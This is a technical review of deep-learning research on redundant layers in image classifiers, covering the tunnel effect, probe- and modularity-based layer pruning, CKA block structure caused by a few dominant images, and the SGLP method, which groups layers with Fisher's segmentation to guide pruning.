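Masarczyk and colleagues compared perceptrons of different depths on CIFAR-10 and found that the tunnel started at the fourth layer in all of them, so adding layers lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. In both VGG-16 and VGG-19, the boundary between extractor and tunnel was at layer 7.

Width had a smaller effect. Cutting the number of channels to a quarter of the usual number moved the VGG boundary from layer 7 to layer 8, and doubling it did not move the boundary. In ResNet-34, the boundary was at layer 24 with a quarter of the channels, layer 20 with the usual number and layer 24 with twice as many, so there is no consistent trend.

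The boundary generally came later when there were more classes. In ResNet-34 on CINIC-10, it was at layer 9 for three or five classes and at layer 17 for all ten. Most of the other shifts were one or two layers, which is hard to distinguish from variation between runs. Two measurements of VGG-19 on the full CIFAR-100 put the boundary at layers 8 and 9, and two of ResNet-34 put it at layers 29 and 31. The number of images seemed to matter less, since VGG-19 had its boundary at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10.

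### Worse representations of unfamiliar pictures

Separability can level off for the training classes while declining for other classes. To test this, Masarczyk and colleagues froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes to tell apart ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel. After that layer, accuracy fell along with the rank.

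VGG-19 and ResNet-34 showed the same decline on several other image datasets. The decline was smallest on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. This makes sense if the later layers keep the distinctions between the training classes and weaken others.

If a layer only shrinks the direction that carries a distinction, a linear probe can still read it. The rank count excludes any direction whose spread is less than about 3% of the largest, even if that direction still holds usable information. The nonlinear steps can permanently destroy information, for example by setting different negative values to zero. Lower probe accuracy alone does not show whether this has happened.

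Later work found that the decline depends heavily on the training data. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. For each network and each unfamiliar data set, they divided the probe accuracy at the last layer before the classifier by the accuracy at the best layer. A ratio of 100% means that no earlier layer does better. Averaged over eight data sets, the ratio was below 80% for 39 networks, between 80% and 90% for 13, between 90% and 95% for eight, and at least 95% for only four.

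Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Harun and colleagues varied one factor at a time:

- **Augmentation:** Training on randomly cropped and mirrored pictures raised the average retained accuracy from 64% to 78%.
- **Depth:** A VGG-style network with 17 layers retained 69%, and one with 11 layers retained 89%.
- **Early pooling:** Leaving out the first two pooling steps for small pictures raised the figure from 65% to 84%. In an 11-layer network, this removed the tunnel entirely.
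- **Classes:** With the number of pictures fixed at 10,000, dividing them among more classes greatly reduced the effect. Adding pictures per class did much less.

Harun and colleagues also stress image resolution, but its effect on retained accuracy was small, and going from 32 to 64 pixels made no significant difference. Resolution had a much larger effect on another of their measures, which multiplies accuracy on familiar data by accuracy on unfamiliar data. That measure can rise simply because higher-resolution images are easier to classify.

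They also examined eight widely used models trained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. The original claim that sufficiently large networks develop a tunnel is therefore too broad. It fits networks trained on small images with few classes much better than the models people usually download.

The two ways of locating the boundary can also disagree. In a 17-layer network trained on 32-pixel images, accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the training classes did not reach 95% of the final accuracy until layer 14. The layers in between made the training classes easier to separate and other classes harder to separate, so they do not fit cleanly into either a group that builds or a group that compresses.

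### Why probe accuracy levels off

Separability can plateau without any change in what the layers do. Towards the end of training, many classifiers approach neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class gather around their average, and the class averages spread out until all pairs are equally far apart. Picking the class with the nearest average then gives the same answer as the network's own classifier. With ten classes, complete collapse leaves at most nine directions of variation, because ten points centred on their average span at most nine dimensions. This explains why the rank falls to about the number of classes.

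In progressive neural collapse, the classes shrink towards their averages layer by layer. Suppose two equally large classes have averages of 1 and −1, inputs are normally distributed around them, and every layer halves the spread. A probe that divides the classes at zero then gives these accuracies:

| Layer | Spread within each class | Variance within / between | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
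| 1 | 2 | 4 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 99.997% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 100% |

The boundary falls at layer 3 under the 95% rule and at layer 4 under the 98% rule, although all five layers do the same thing. Accuracy levels off because it cannot exceed 100%, so a long plateau in probe accuracy is consistent with the law of data separation, as is a long plateau in the GDV.

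In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) propose that training favours solutions that use few layers, which would explain why the plateau starts at the same layer in networks of different depths. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest-average rule misclassifies no more than a chosen share of the training examples. Their minimal depth hypothesis states that each data set has a depth L₀ at which the classes become approximately separable by this rule, and remain so in later layers, in any network at least that deep. The hypothesis covers perceptrons and convolutional networks with layers of constant size, trained by a standard method that penalises large weights.

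When Galanti and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones, the effective depth increased. Random labels have to be memorised one by one, so fitting them plausibly takes more layers. The fixed boundary that Masarczyk and colleagues found in their perceptrons also fits the hypothesis, although they used a different classifier.

Galanti and colleagues note that the depth at which a trained network separates the classes may not be the minimum, because other weights might separate them in fewer layers. Training shorter networks from scratch is a better test of how much depth is needed. When Masarczyk and colleagues did this with VGG-19, accuracy stayed about the same until the network was shorter than the original extractor. The extractor was therefore about as deep as this design and training method required, even if a shallower solution exists.

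In larger models, the least useful layers may be in the middle. *Are all layers created equal* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) extended the study of progressive collapse to larger models and harder data. In deeper models, the middle layers added little to the collapse, while the layers near the output strengthened it considerably and were important for accuracy on new data. These late layers were also more prone to memorising wrong labels. Cutting every layer after the first flat stretch would be a mistake in such a network.

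### Removing layers on a plateau

Engineers were using plateaus to shorten networks before the term "tunnel" was introduced. Chen and Zhao (2018), in *Shallowing Deep Networks*, trained a probe after every layer and removed each layer that improved probe accuracy over the previous layer by less than 1.5% of the original network's accuracy. In residual networks, they treated each block as one layer. They then used knowledge distillation, retraining the shorter network to match both the correct labels and the original network's outputs.

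On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 lost 87.9% of its parameters and 38.9% of its computation, while its accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 93.47%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 72.38% to 73.43%.

A threshold applied to each layer separately can miss gradual improvement, since ten consecutive layers that each add one percentage point can all fall below it even though together they add ten. Retraining can also hide a poor choice of layers to remove. When Chen and Zhao removed blocks from ResNet-56 at random and retrained it, the network reached 92.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.29% when their method chose the same number of blocks and 93.03% for the original.

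In *DBP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) ranked residual blocks by how much each one changed the probe's accuracy, then removed the lowest-ranked blocks in three rounds, retraining after each. The choice of blocks mattered more here, perhaps because they removed far more of the network. After they cut a 164-layer ResNet to 20 layers, it reached 92.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 91.15% for random removal. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 69.67% and 66.76%, although the random results varied widely. Both methods lost some accuracy, since the uncut network had scored 94.17% on CIFAR-10 and 73.32% on CIFAR-100.

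A third criterion, modularity, avoids training probes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, usually took 500 test pictures and connected each one to the three most similar pictures by cosine similarity in a given layer. Modularity measures how far these connections stay within classes:

Q = (1/2W) · Σᵢⱼ ( aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2W ) · δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between pictures i and j, sᵢ is the total weight of picture i's connections, and W is the total weight of all connections. The last factor is 1 if both pictures belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. Q is the share of connection weight within classes minus the share expected by chance. With ten equally connected classes, the share expected by chance is 0.1, so Q is 0.7 if 80% of the weight is within classes and reaches its maximum of 0.9 if all of it is.

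Modularity generally rose with depth, but it plateaued or dipped when a network was large for its data set. The plateau came at the end of VGG-19 and in the middle of a ResNet-152 trained on 50 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-152 trained on all of ImageNet had no plateau. When Lu and colleagues removed up to six layers from the end of VGG-19 and retrained it on CIFAR-10, the plateau disappeared and the accuracy stayed similar.

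They also removed layers from the smaller VGG-11, where modularity was still rising:

| Data | Modularity added by the layer | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.01 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.57 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.37 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.26 | 2.11 points |

Removing layers that add more modularity causes a larger loss. Lu and colleagues call the two changes proportional, but these numbers support only the weaker claim, since the loss per unit of modularity ranges from 1 to about 8 points.

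All three methods have results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, each with retraining:

| Criterion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Computation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe threshold | 93.03% | 93.29% | 34.8% |
| Ranking by probe gain | 93.72% | 93.39% | 53.4% |
| Modularity | 93.27% | 93.38% | 60.3% |

Modularity removed the most computation, but the accuracies give little basis for ranking the methods, because the starting networks differed by up to 0.69 points and, with 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.25 points. Accuracy fell more on harder data. When Wang and colleagues removed 40% of the blocks of ResNet-50, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to 74.74%, and removing half lowered it to 72.44%.

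Sciandra and colleagues cut the network during training instead. After each pass through the data, they compute every layer's ratio of within-class to between-class variance, the same simple ratio used in the results on linear networks. They assign a layer to the extractor if its ratio has risen since the first pass, and to the later group, which will be removed, if it has fallen. Once these assignments have stayed the same for 15 passes, they replace the later group with a small classifier and continue training.

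Over 21 combinations of network and data, this cut removed between 35.2% and 94.2% of the parameters, with accuracy statistically indistinguishable from full training. The upper figure is a poor guide to how many layers were removed, because VGG networks have a large share of their parameters near the output. The connections between VGG's two 4,096-unit layers alone have almost 17 million weights. Networks cut at many other layers also did well when Sciandra and colleagues trained them from scratch, so the success of this cut is weak evidence that the ratio finds a real boundary.

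### Layers that improve nothing but still matter

Layers on the plateau still change the representation. The tests on unfamiliar data show that these layers make other classes harder to separate. A probe trained on the original labels cannot detect that change.

Such layers can also matter for the original task. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the weights of VGG-19's tunnel layers to their values before training, the network's accuracy dropped sharply, even though those weights had changed relatively little. A reset is harsher than a deletion because the layer still transforms its input, but with untrained weights. The drop still shows that the trained network relied on what those layers had learned, although a shorter network trained from scratch could perform the task without them.

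Wang and colleagues give a more direct example. In ResNet-110, some blocks lowered the accuracy of the probe, but removing one of them still lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.45 percentage points. Removing one of the other blocks lowered it by 0.97 points. The change in probe accuracy correctly indicated which blocks were less important, but it wrongly implied that the network would do better without them.

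One possible reason is that a block can prepare information for a later one, as the layer that held the product xy did in the earlier example. Such a block would not improve the probe's accuracy, but the next block would fail without it.

Experiments that swap later layers between two versions of a network give conflicting results. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the extractor saved after the first task with the tunnel saved after the second, accuracy on the first task was 92.5%, compared with 92.04% for the original pair. They concluded that the tunnel's compression does not depend on the task. But the second round of training started from the weights of the first, so the tunnel may simply have changed little. When the tasks had different numbers of classes, a tunnel retrained on the task with fewer classes did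 poorly on the other.

Harun and colleagues repeated the exchange with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet-100 classes, using the same 95% rule to find the tunnel. Accuracy on the first task fell from 64.04% to 37.64% with 32-pixel images, and from 74.36% to 54.32% with 224-pixel images. Both drops are far larger than 5% of the network's final accuracy, which is the most the tunnel accounts for under the rule. The later layers had adapted to the specific form of the earlier layers' output, and probes don't measure this dependence because a new probe is trained on each layer.

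Deleting a layer and measuring the network's accuracy avoids having to infer the layer's importance from probes. In *Till the Layers Collapse*, Liao, Hezbri and colleagues (2025) rank layers by the network's accuracy after each has been removed. When they remove a layer, they keep a linear substitute for the units that are usually active. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, removing certain layers reduced the validation loss (the error measure on held-out images). The ranking applies to one removal at a time, so they recompute it after each round of removal and retraining.

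## Blocks of similar layers in very wide and very deep image classifiers

CKA does not need the class labels that probes use to reveal a plateau, but in an early experiment it identified much the same layers. Kornblith and colleagues took a plain 10-layer classifier, without residual connections, and repeated its layers to build networks with 18, 34 and 66 layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to that of the last layer. Probe accuracy in this network also stopped rising less than halfway through, while in the shallower networks it kept improving with depth.

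Those extra layers clearly did little good, since a network less than a sixth as deep was more accurate. A 62-layer residual network had no such region. But the same pattern later appeared in even larger residual networks that classified images very well, and it is much harder to interpret there.

### Block structure in larger residual networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained a family of ResNets that differ only in depth and width. Each has three residual stages, which are runs of layers that work at the same image resolution. A width of 10× means ten times the usual number of channels in every layer. For each design, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed the similarity matrix of each.

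A wide network produces too many activations on a whole test set to hold in memory, so "Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" computed the terms in the CKA formula on batches of 256 images and averaged each term across batches before calculating the score. It also included every intermediate representation, even those inside the residual blocks, so the similarity matrix for a 164-layer network has more than 500 rows.

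In the smaller networks, the matrix shows only the checkerboard pattern that residual connections cause. In the larger ones, a big bright square called the block structure also appears, usually in the last two residual stages. It can span many residual blocks.

| Layers | Width | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Block structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1× | 93.8% | no |
| 38 | 2× | 95.1% | no |
| 38 | 10× | 95.7% | yes |
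| 44 | 1× | 94.0% | no |
| 110 | 1× | 94.3% | yes |
| 164 | 1× | 94.4% | yes |

In this table, the 38-layer network with block structure is more accurate than the narrower networks of the same depth, and the two deep networks are more accurate than the shallower networks of the same width. The bright square in these networks is therefore not a sign of failed training, although it seemed to be one in the 66-layer plain network.

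Whether a block of similar layers appears depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the design fixed and trained on fewer images, the block appeared in narrower and shallower networks too. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, deep networks needed more layers before they developed it.

Residual connections are not the cause either, because wide networks still developed the square after Nguyen and colleagues removed the connections. The researchers could not run the same check on very deep networks, which train badly without residual connections.

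The representations inside the square were highly dissimilar from one training run to the next, even though every layer there resembled its neighbours within a run. Outside the square, layers at the same position in two separately trained networks had fairly similar representations. This difference did not fit the idea that the layers in the square simply hold a finished representation of the image.

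### Flat probe accuracy and small losses from deletion

Probe accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without block structure, but improved little inside the square in networks with it. Nguyen and colleagues then deleted residual blocks one after another, starting from the end of each residual stage. They kept the residual connections, so the input of a deleted block passed on unchanged. Deleting blocks from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with block structure, but reduced it more in networks without it.

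Nguyen and colleagues wrote on Google's research blog that one can prune some of these layers "without affecting the final performance". Their paper claims only that pruning some of them has a minimal effect.

However, deleting one residual block usually lowers accuracy only slightly. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet without retraining. Almost none of the 54 deletions noticeably changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, except those of blocks that reduce the image resolution. By contrast, deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced accuracy to chance.

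Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. The signal can go through or around each residual block, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these paths and leaves the rest intact, whereas deleting a layer from a VGG breaks its only path. The paths share weights, so they are not really separate networks, but comparing them to separate networks explains why the damage builds up gradually. When they deleted ten blocks at random, the error rate rose from about 6% to about 20%, and deleting twenty caused a severe drop in performance.

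Their network may have had block structure itself, since 110-layer networks of a similar design did, so their results don't show how well a residual network without it would perform after deletions. Comparing training runs that used the same design and data is more informative. Across these runs, the loss from deleting blocks seemed to depend on how large and clear the bright square was, and depth and width cannot explain the difference because they did not vary. However, Nguyen and colleagues state this link cautiously and do not quantify it.

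### How one component can fix the score

To find out what the similar layers share, Nguyen and colleagues expressed CKA in terms of each layer's principal components. These are perpendicular directions in the layer's representation space, ordered from the one with the most variance (the first principal component) to the one with the least. Each component has a variance, λ, and a unit vector, u, with one entry per input that records how far the input lies along that direction.

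CKA compares two tables that list how alike each pair of inputs is. For a centred layer, this table is a sum with one term per component:

XXᵀ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

Let the second layer have variances μ and vectors w. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives one term for every pair of components, namely the product of their variances times the squared dot product of their vectors. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives the score:

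CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

If the first component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, the product λ₁μ₁ dwarfs every other product, and it cancels against the denominator. What remains is

CKA(X, Y) ≈ (u₁ · w₁)²

The score then tests only whether the two layers order and space the inputs in the same way along a single direction.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose the first component holds a share p of the variance in both layers, and ten other components split the rest evenly. If the two layers have the same first component but are otherwise unrelated, the formula gives p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/10). If only the first component differs, it gives 1 minus that number.

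| Share of variance in the first component | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA if only the first component is the same | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| CKA if only the first component differs | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

When one direction accounts for 90% of the variance in each layer's representation, two layers can count as nearly identical even if they match only in that direction. They can also count as unrelated when that is the only direction in which they differ. The other 10% of the variance could contain all the information that distinguishes cats from trucks.

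Measurements on the trained networks fit this account. The first component explained most of the variance in layers inside the bright square, but not in other layers. A matrix of the squared dot products between first components alone looked much like the CKA matrix. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and computed CKA again, the square almost vanished. Doing the same to small networks hardly changed their matrices.

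So the similar layers share one dominant direction, which they pass from layer to layer. That direction differs between training runs, and this difference alone makes the runs look unrelated even if their other components agree. This result did not explain what the direction represents or why two equally accurate networks learn different ones.

### A few images with the same background

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found the answer a year later, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, by measuring how far out each test image lies along the first component. Most images lie close to the middle, but a small group, which they call dominant datapoints, lies orders of magnitude further out than the median image. The same images are dominant throughout the bright square, and networks without a square have no such group.

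The dominant images resemble each other in visual features such as background color, rather than in the kind of object they show. They all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another network of the same design trained from a different starting point. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue, the shared feature could be a clear pink background or large dark spots.

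These images produce very large activations in the layers of the square, and the activations of different dominant images point in similar directions. To check that background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the colour of its top left pixel. A solid blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the blue-background photograph it came from, while a solid white one had a much weaker effect. In the second network the reverse was true, and solid green had little effect on either network.

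Very few images can dominate a layer in this way. Suppose 1% of the images have vectors of length 50 that all point in the same direction. The other 99% have vectors of length 1 that average to zero and lie at right angles to that direction. The variance along the shared direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 50² = 24.75, and the variance in all other directions together is 0.99, so the first component holds 96% of the total. Now take a second layer built the same way, with the same 1% of images far from the rest but an unrelated arrangement of the other 99%. The CKA between the two layers is still at least 0.998, even though it is 0 when computed on the 99% alone.

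Nguyen and colleagues tried the equivalent on real networks by dropping the most dominant images from the set used to compute CKA, without changing the networks themselves. Leaving out the top 10% completely removed the block structure in all three 164-layer networks they examined, and in one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. The bright square therefore reflects how the network processes a minority of its inputs, and the matrix for the other images shows no long run of nearly identical layers.

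Outlying points can lower the score just as drastically. Suppose two copies of a representation are identical except for one point, which starts at a typical distance from the centre and moves further away in one copy. A theorem in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) implies that CKA then falls towards about √d / n, where n is the number of inputs and d is the effective number of dimensions. With 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is about 0.001. A low score between two training runs could therefore arise mostly because the outliers in each run are images with different background colours.

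The block of similar layers forms early in training. In a 110-layer network, the first principal component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the bright square in the similarity matrix changed little in shape after the first 20 of 300 passes through the data. The images responsible for the square kept changing for much longer. The matrix can therefore look stable during training while the layers' representations change a lot.

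In the image classifiers studied in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), the positions of very large activations varied by class but were the same for images within a class, so large activations don't always depend on the background. Language models also have very large activations, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces to one or two early layers.

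### Other versions of CKA

Linear CKA uses dot products between vectors, so long vectors influence it heavily. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other kernels (rules for scoring how similar two inputs are): cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and the Gaussian kernel, which uses the distance between vectors.

All the kernels gave similar matrices for a small network, but the matrices differed a lot for the large ones, and linear CKA produced the strongest squares. The cosine kernel separates the dominant images from the rest because their representations point in a distinct direction, but it prevents a few of them from outweighing everything else. The Gaussian kernel treats dominant images as unlike all others, including one another, because their representations lie far apart even when they point the same way.

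How much this helps depends on how common the dominant images are. In one batch of 128 images, a wide 38-layer network had 14 dominant images, while the 164-layer network had only 2. Every kernel could be affected, and whenever a matrix showed a large square, leaving out the dominant images removed it. Scores based only on the order of distances offer better protection. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* shows that the effect of outliers on these scores has a limit that depends only on the share of outliers.

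The block structure can also depend on the test images, so a group of layers found with one set of pictures may not appear with another. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure looked much the same on slightly corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and on CIFAR-100, but the similarity matrices were very different on the tissue images of Patch Camelyon.

### Training the block structure away

If a network needed the block structure to work well, preventing it should lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tried several ways to prevent it. Colour augmentation randomly drops colour channels and shifts brightness, contrast and hue during training, which makes background colour a less reliable signal. It reduced the block structure considerably, as did training on batches of 16 images instead of 128 and starting from a network already trained on other data. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly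 mixes parallel branches of the network during training, eliminated the block structure at every network size they tested.

The most direct method penalises the first component itself. At each training step, they estimated its share of the variance in a layer and added a penalty to the training objective if the share exceeded 20%:

penalty = α · max(share − 0.2, 0)

The constant α sets the strength. With this penalty, the block structure disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly.

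| Training data | Layers | Width | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | 56 | 1× | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | 38 | 10× | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 | 1× | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 | 10× | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 | 1× | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 10× | 80.5% | 81.1% |

The gains on the full CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much. Those on CIFAR-100 and on the reduced data set are larger, but they don't prove that dominant images had been limiting the networks' performance. The penalty adds a setting to tune, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it may help in other ways. It is safer to conclude that these networks don't need the block structure.

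Davari and colleagues reached the same conclusion by retraining wide 34-layer ResNets to reproduce their original outputs while matching the similarity matrix of a network of normal width. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the normal width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a small classifier until all of its layers had high CKA with one another, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. The retraining didn't specify how to raise CKA. When they plotted the last hidden layer, a group of images from a single class had moved far away from all the others in one direction. Much the same effect produces block structure in large networks, where a few points lie so far from the rest that they dominate CKA.

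### Are the layers in the block redundant?

The deletion experiments seem to conflict with the finding about dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues could delete residual blocks from the bright square with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that these layers were redundant. But at most a tenth of the images produced the square, and test accuracy depends mostly on the rest. The matrix provides no evidence that the layers are nearly identical for those other images.

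Both results can be true because they concern different things. Deletion tests whether the network still works without a block. In the networks tested, deleting blocks had little effect on average test accuracy, at least in the middle residual stage. That is good evidence that some of the trained blocks were removable, but it doesn't show that they did nothing or that every image was unaffected. If a deletion had made the network misclassify every image in a dominant group making up 1% of the test images, average accuracy would have fallen by at most one percentage point.

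The layers inside a block still compute nonlinear transformations. Most of them use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the inputs to ReLU were always positive, it would do nothing, and a run of such layers would collapse into a single linear transformation. Nguyen and colleagues found that activations were zero about as often inside a block as outside it, so the layers aren't similar simply because they have become linear. This is only weak evidence that the layers are useful, though, because a layer can compute something complicated that later layers don't depend on.

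The dominant images make the matrix weaker evidence that the layers are redundant, but they don't show that the layers are necessary. The bright square disappears when these images are removed, so the representations of ordinary images do change from layer to layer. Those changes may still be irrelevant to the classification, and the flat probe accuracy suggests that many of them are. But Davari and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2021) in which removing low-variance components clearly lowered probe accuracy while barely changing CKA. Here too, the low-variance components could contain small changes that matter.

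The most plausible explanation for why the bright square coincided with removable blocks is a common cause. A network that is large for its data has more layers than it needs, and it also tends to develop dominant images. The square would then indicate that the network has spare capacity, but not which layers are spare. The comparison between training runs suggests a closer link, since the size of the network and of the data set was the same in all of them. But that evidence is limited, and some other difference between the runs could have affected both the square and the losses.

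Deleting blocks from networks trained with the penalty on the first component would be a better test. If accuracy still fell only slightly, the bright square would be incidental to redundancy. If it fell much more than without the penalty, the dominant direction might be part of what makes the blocks removable, although the penalty itself could also have made the layers less redundant. Nguyen and colleagues do not report this experiment in either study.

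The accuracies of shorter networks give some evidence, independent of CKA, that much of the depth was unnecessary for CIFAR-10. At normal width, a 56-layer ResNet reached 94.2%, only 0.2 points below the 164-layer one. At ten times the normal width, a 14-layer network reached 96.0% and a 38-layer one 95.7%. But these networks were trained separately, so an engineer can't tell from their accuracies which layers of the deeper network to delete.

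## Algorithms that divide a network into layer groups

An engineer who wants to shorten a network can group its layers by similarity and keep only a few from each group. This grouping requires an algorithm that takes a matrix of similarities between layers and assigns each layer to a group. Researchers have proposed several such algorithms, which can produce different groups from the same matrix.

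### Finding the cheapest division

Layers come in a fixed order, so the simplest rules require every group to be a run of consecutive layers. Dividing a network then means choosing where to cut it. A 32-layer network can be cut in 31 places, so there are about 20 million ways to divide it into ten groups with nine cuts.

Fisher's optimal segmentation, a statistical method for ordered data, finds the best division without trying them all. It needs a cost for every possible group, which should be low when the layers in the group are alike. Let D(i, n) be the cost of a single group that runs from layer i to layer n, and let C(n, k) be the lowest total cost of dividing the first n layers into k groups. With one group, C(n, 1) is simply D(1, n). For more groups,

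C(n, k) = minᵢ [ C(i − 1, k − 1) + D(i, n) ]

Here, i is the first layer of the last group. For any i, dividing the layers before it is a smaller problem of the same kind, which the algorithm has already solved. The algorithm stores the best i at every step, then uses these values to find the group boundaries from last to first. This technique, called dynamic programming, needs about 3,400 additions for 32 layers and ten groups.

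Take a network with six layers. Any two of layers 1 to 3 have a similarity of 0.9, and so do any two of layers 4 to 6. A layer from the first half and a layer from the second have a similarity of 0.3. Let the cost of a group be 1 minus the similarity, added up over all pairs in the group. Without a cut, six pairs cost 0.1 each and nine pairs cost 0.7 each, which makes 6.9. With two groups, the algorithm compares five cuts:

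| Cut after layer | Cost of the first group | Cost of the second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

The cheapest cut is the one after layer 3, where the similarity drops.

### SGLP

Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *SGLP*, use Fisher's method to prune image classifiers and language models. Their procedure has five steps:

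1. Run a batch of inputs through the trained network and compute the CKA of every pair of layers.
2. Add up each row of the matrix. Every layer now has a single number, its total similarity to all layers.
3. Divide this list of totals into k groups with Fisher's method. The cost of a group is the sum of the squared differences between its layers' totals and their average.
4. In each group, score every possible combination of layers and keep the best one.
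5. Retrain the shortened network.

The printed formula for step 3 uses the average over the whole network, which would give every division the same score. The formula therefore only works with each group's own average, as in Fisher's method.

For image classifiers, the score in step 4 is based on gradients, which measure how strongly the training error responds to a small change in each weight. The layers in a combination keep their trained weights, and the other layers get random ones. The score is the square root of the sum of all squared gradients, and Li and colleagues assume that a higher score means a better combination. The score is fast to compute because it requires no training. But most of the network's other weights are random, so the score can't measure how well the layers in a combination work with the trained layers around them. For language models, the score is perplexity,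 which measures how badly a model predicts text.

The surest benefit of the groups is a shorter search. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Generic Layer Pruning Method for Signal Modulation Recognition Deep Learning Models*, use nearly the same procedure on networks that identify how a radio signal is encoded. In their example, a 20-layer network has 1,048,575 possible combinations of layers. If the network is divided into groups of five, seven and eight layers, searching each group separately takes 31 + 127 + 255 = 413 tests.

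### How adding up the rows can hide a boundary

A row total shows how much similarity a layer has in total, but not which layers it resembles. In the six-layer example, every layer has a total of 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 3.7, so every possible division has no variation within any group. Fisher's method receives only these totals, so it cannot detect the boundary after layer 3, even though that boundary is clear in the matrix.

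SGLP and the paper on radio signals, which share authors, both describe this step. Real matrices are rarely so evenly balanced. If the first group had two layers and the second had four, the totals would be 3.1 and 4.3, and the boundary would reappear, but only because the groups differ in size.

Row totals can also produce groups that are not in the matrix. Suppose similarity declines steadily with distance, from 0.9 between neighbours to 0.5 between layers 1 and 6. The totals are then 4.5, 4.9, 5.1, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.5, because the middle layers are close to more of the others. The lowest-cost division into three groups puts layer 1 alone, layers 2 to 5 together and layer 6 alone. These groups reflect only the positions of the layers, although they look like early, middle and late stages. Using the cost over pairs, as in the first example, avoids both problems.

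### Pruning results with and without groups

On image classifiers, SGLP compares well with the two older methods that use linear probes:

| Network and data | Method | Accuracy after pruning | Computation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Chen and Zhao | 93.47% | 38.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SGLP | 94.43% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 93.39% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | SGLP | 93.83% | 52.6% |
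| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | Chen and Zhao | 69.78% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | SGLP | 70.03% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 74.74% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SGLP | 75.71% | 21.3% |
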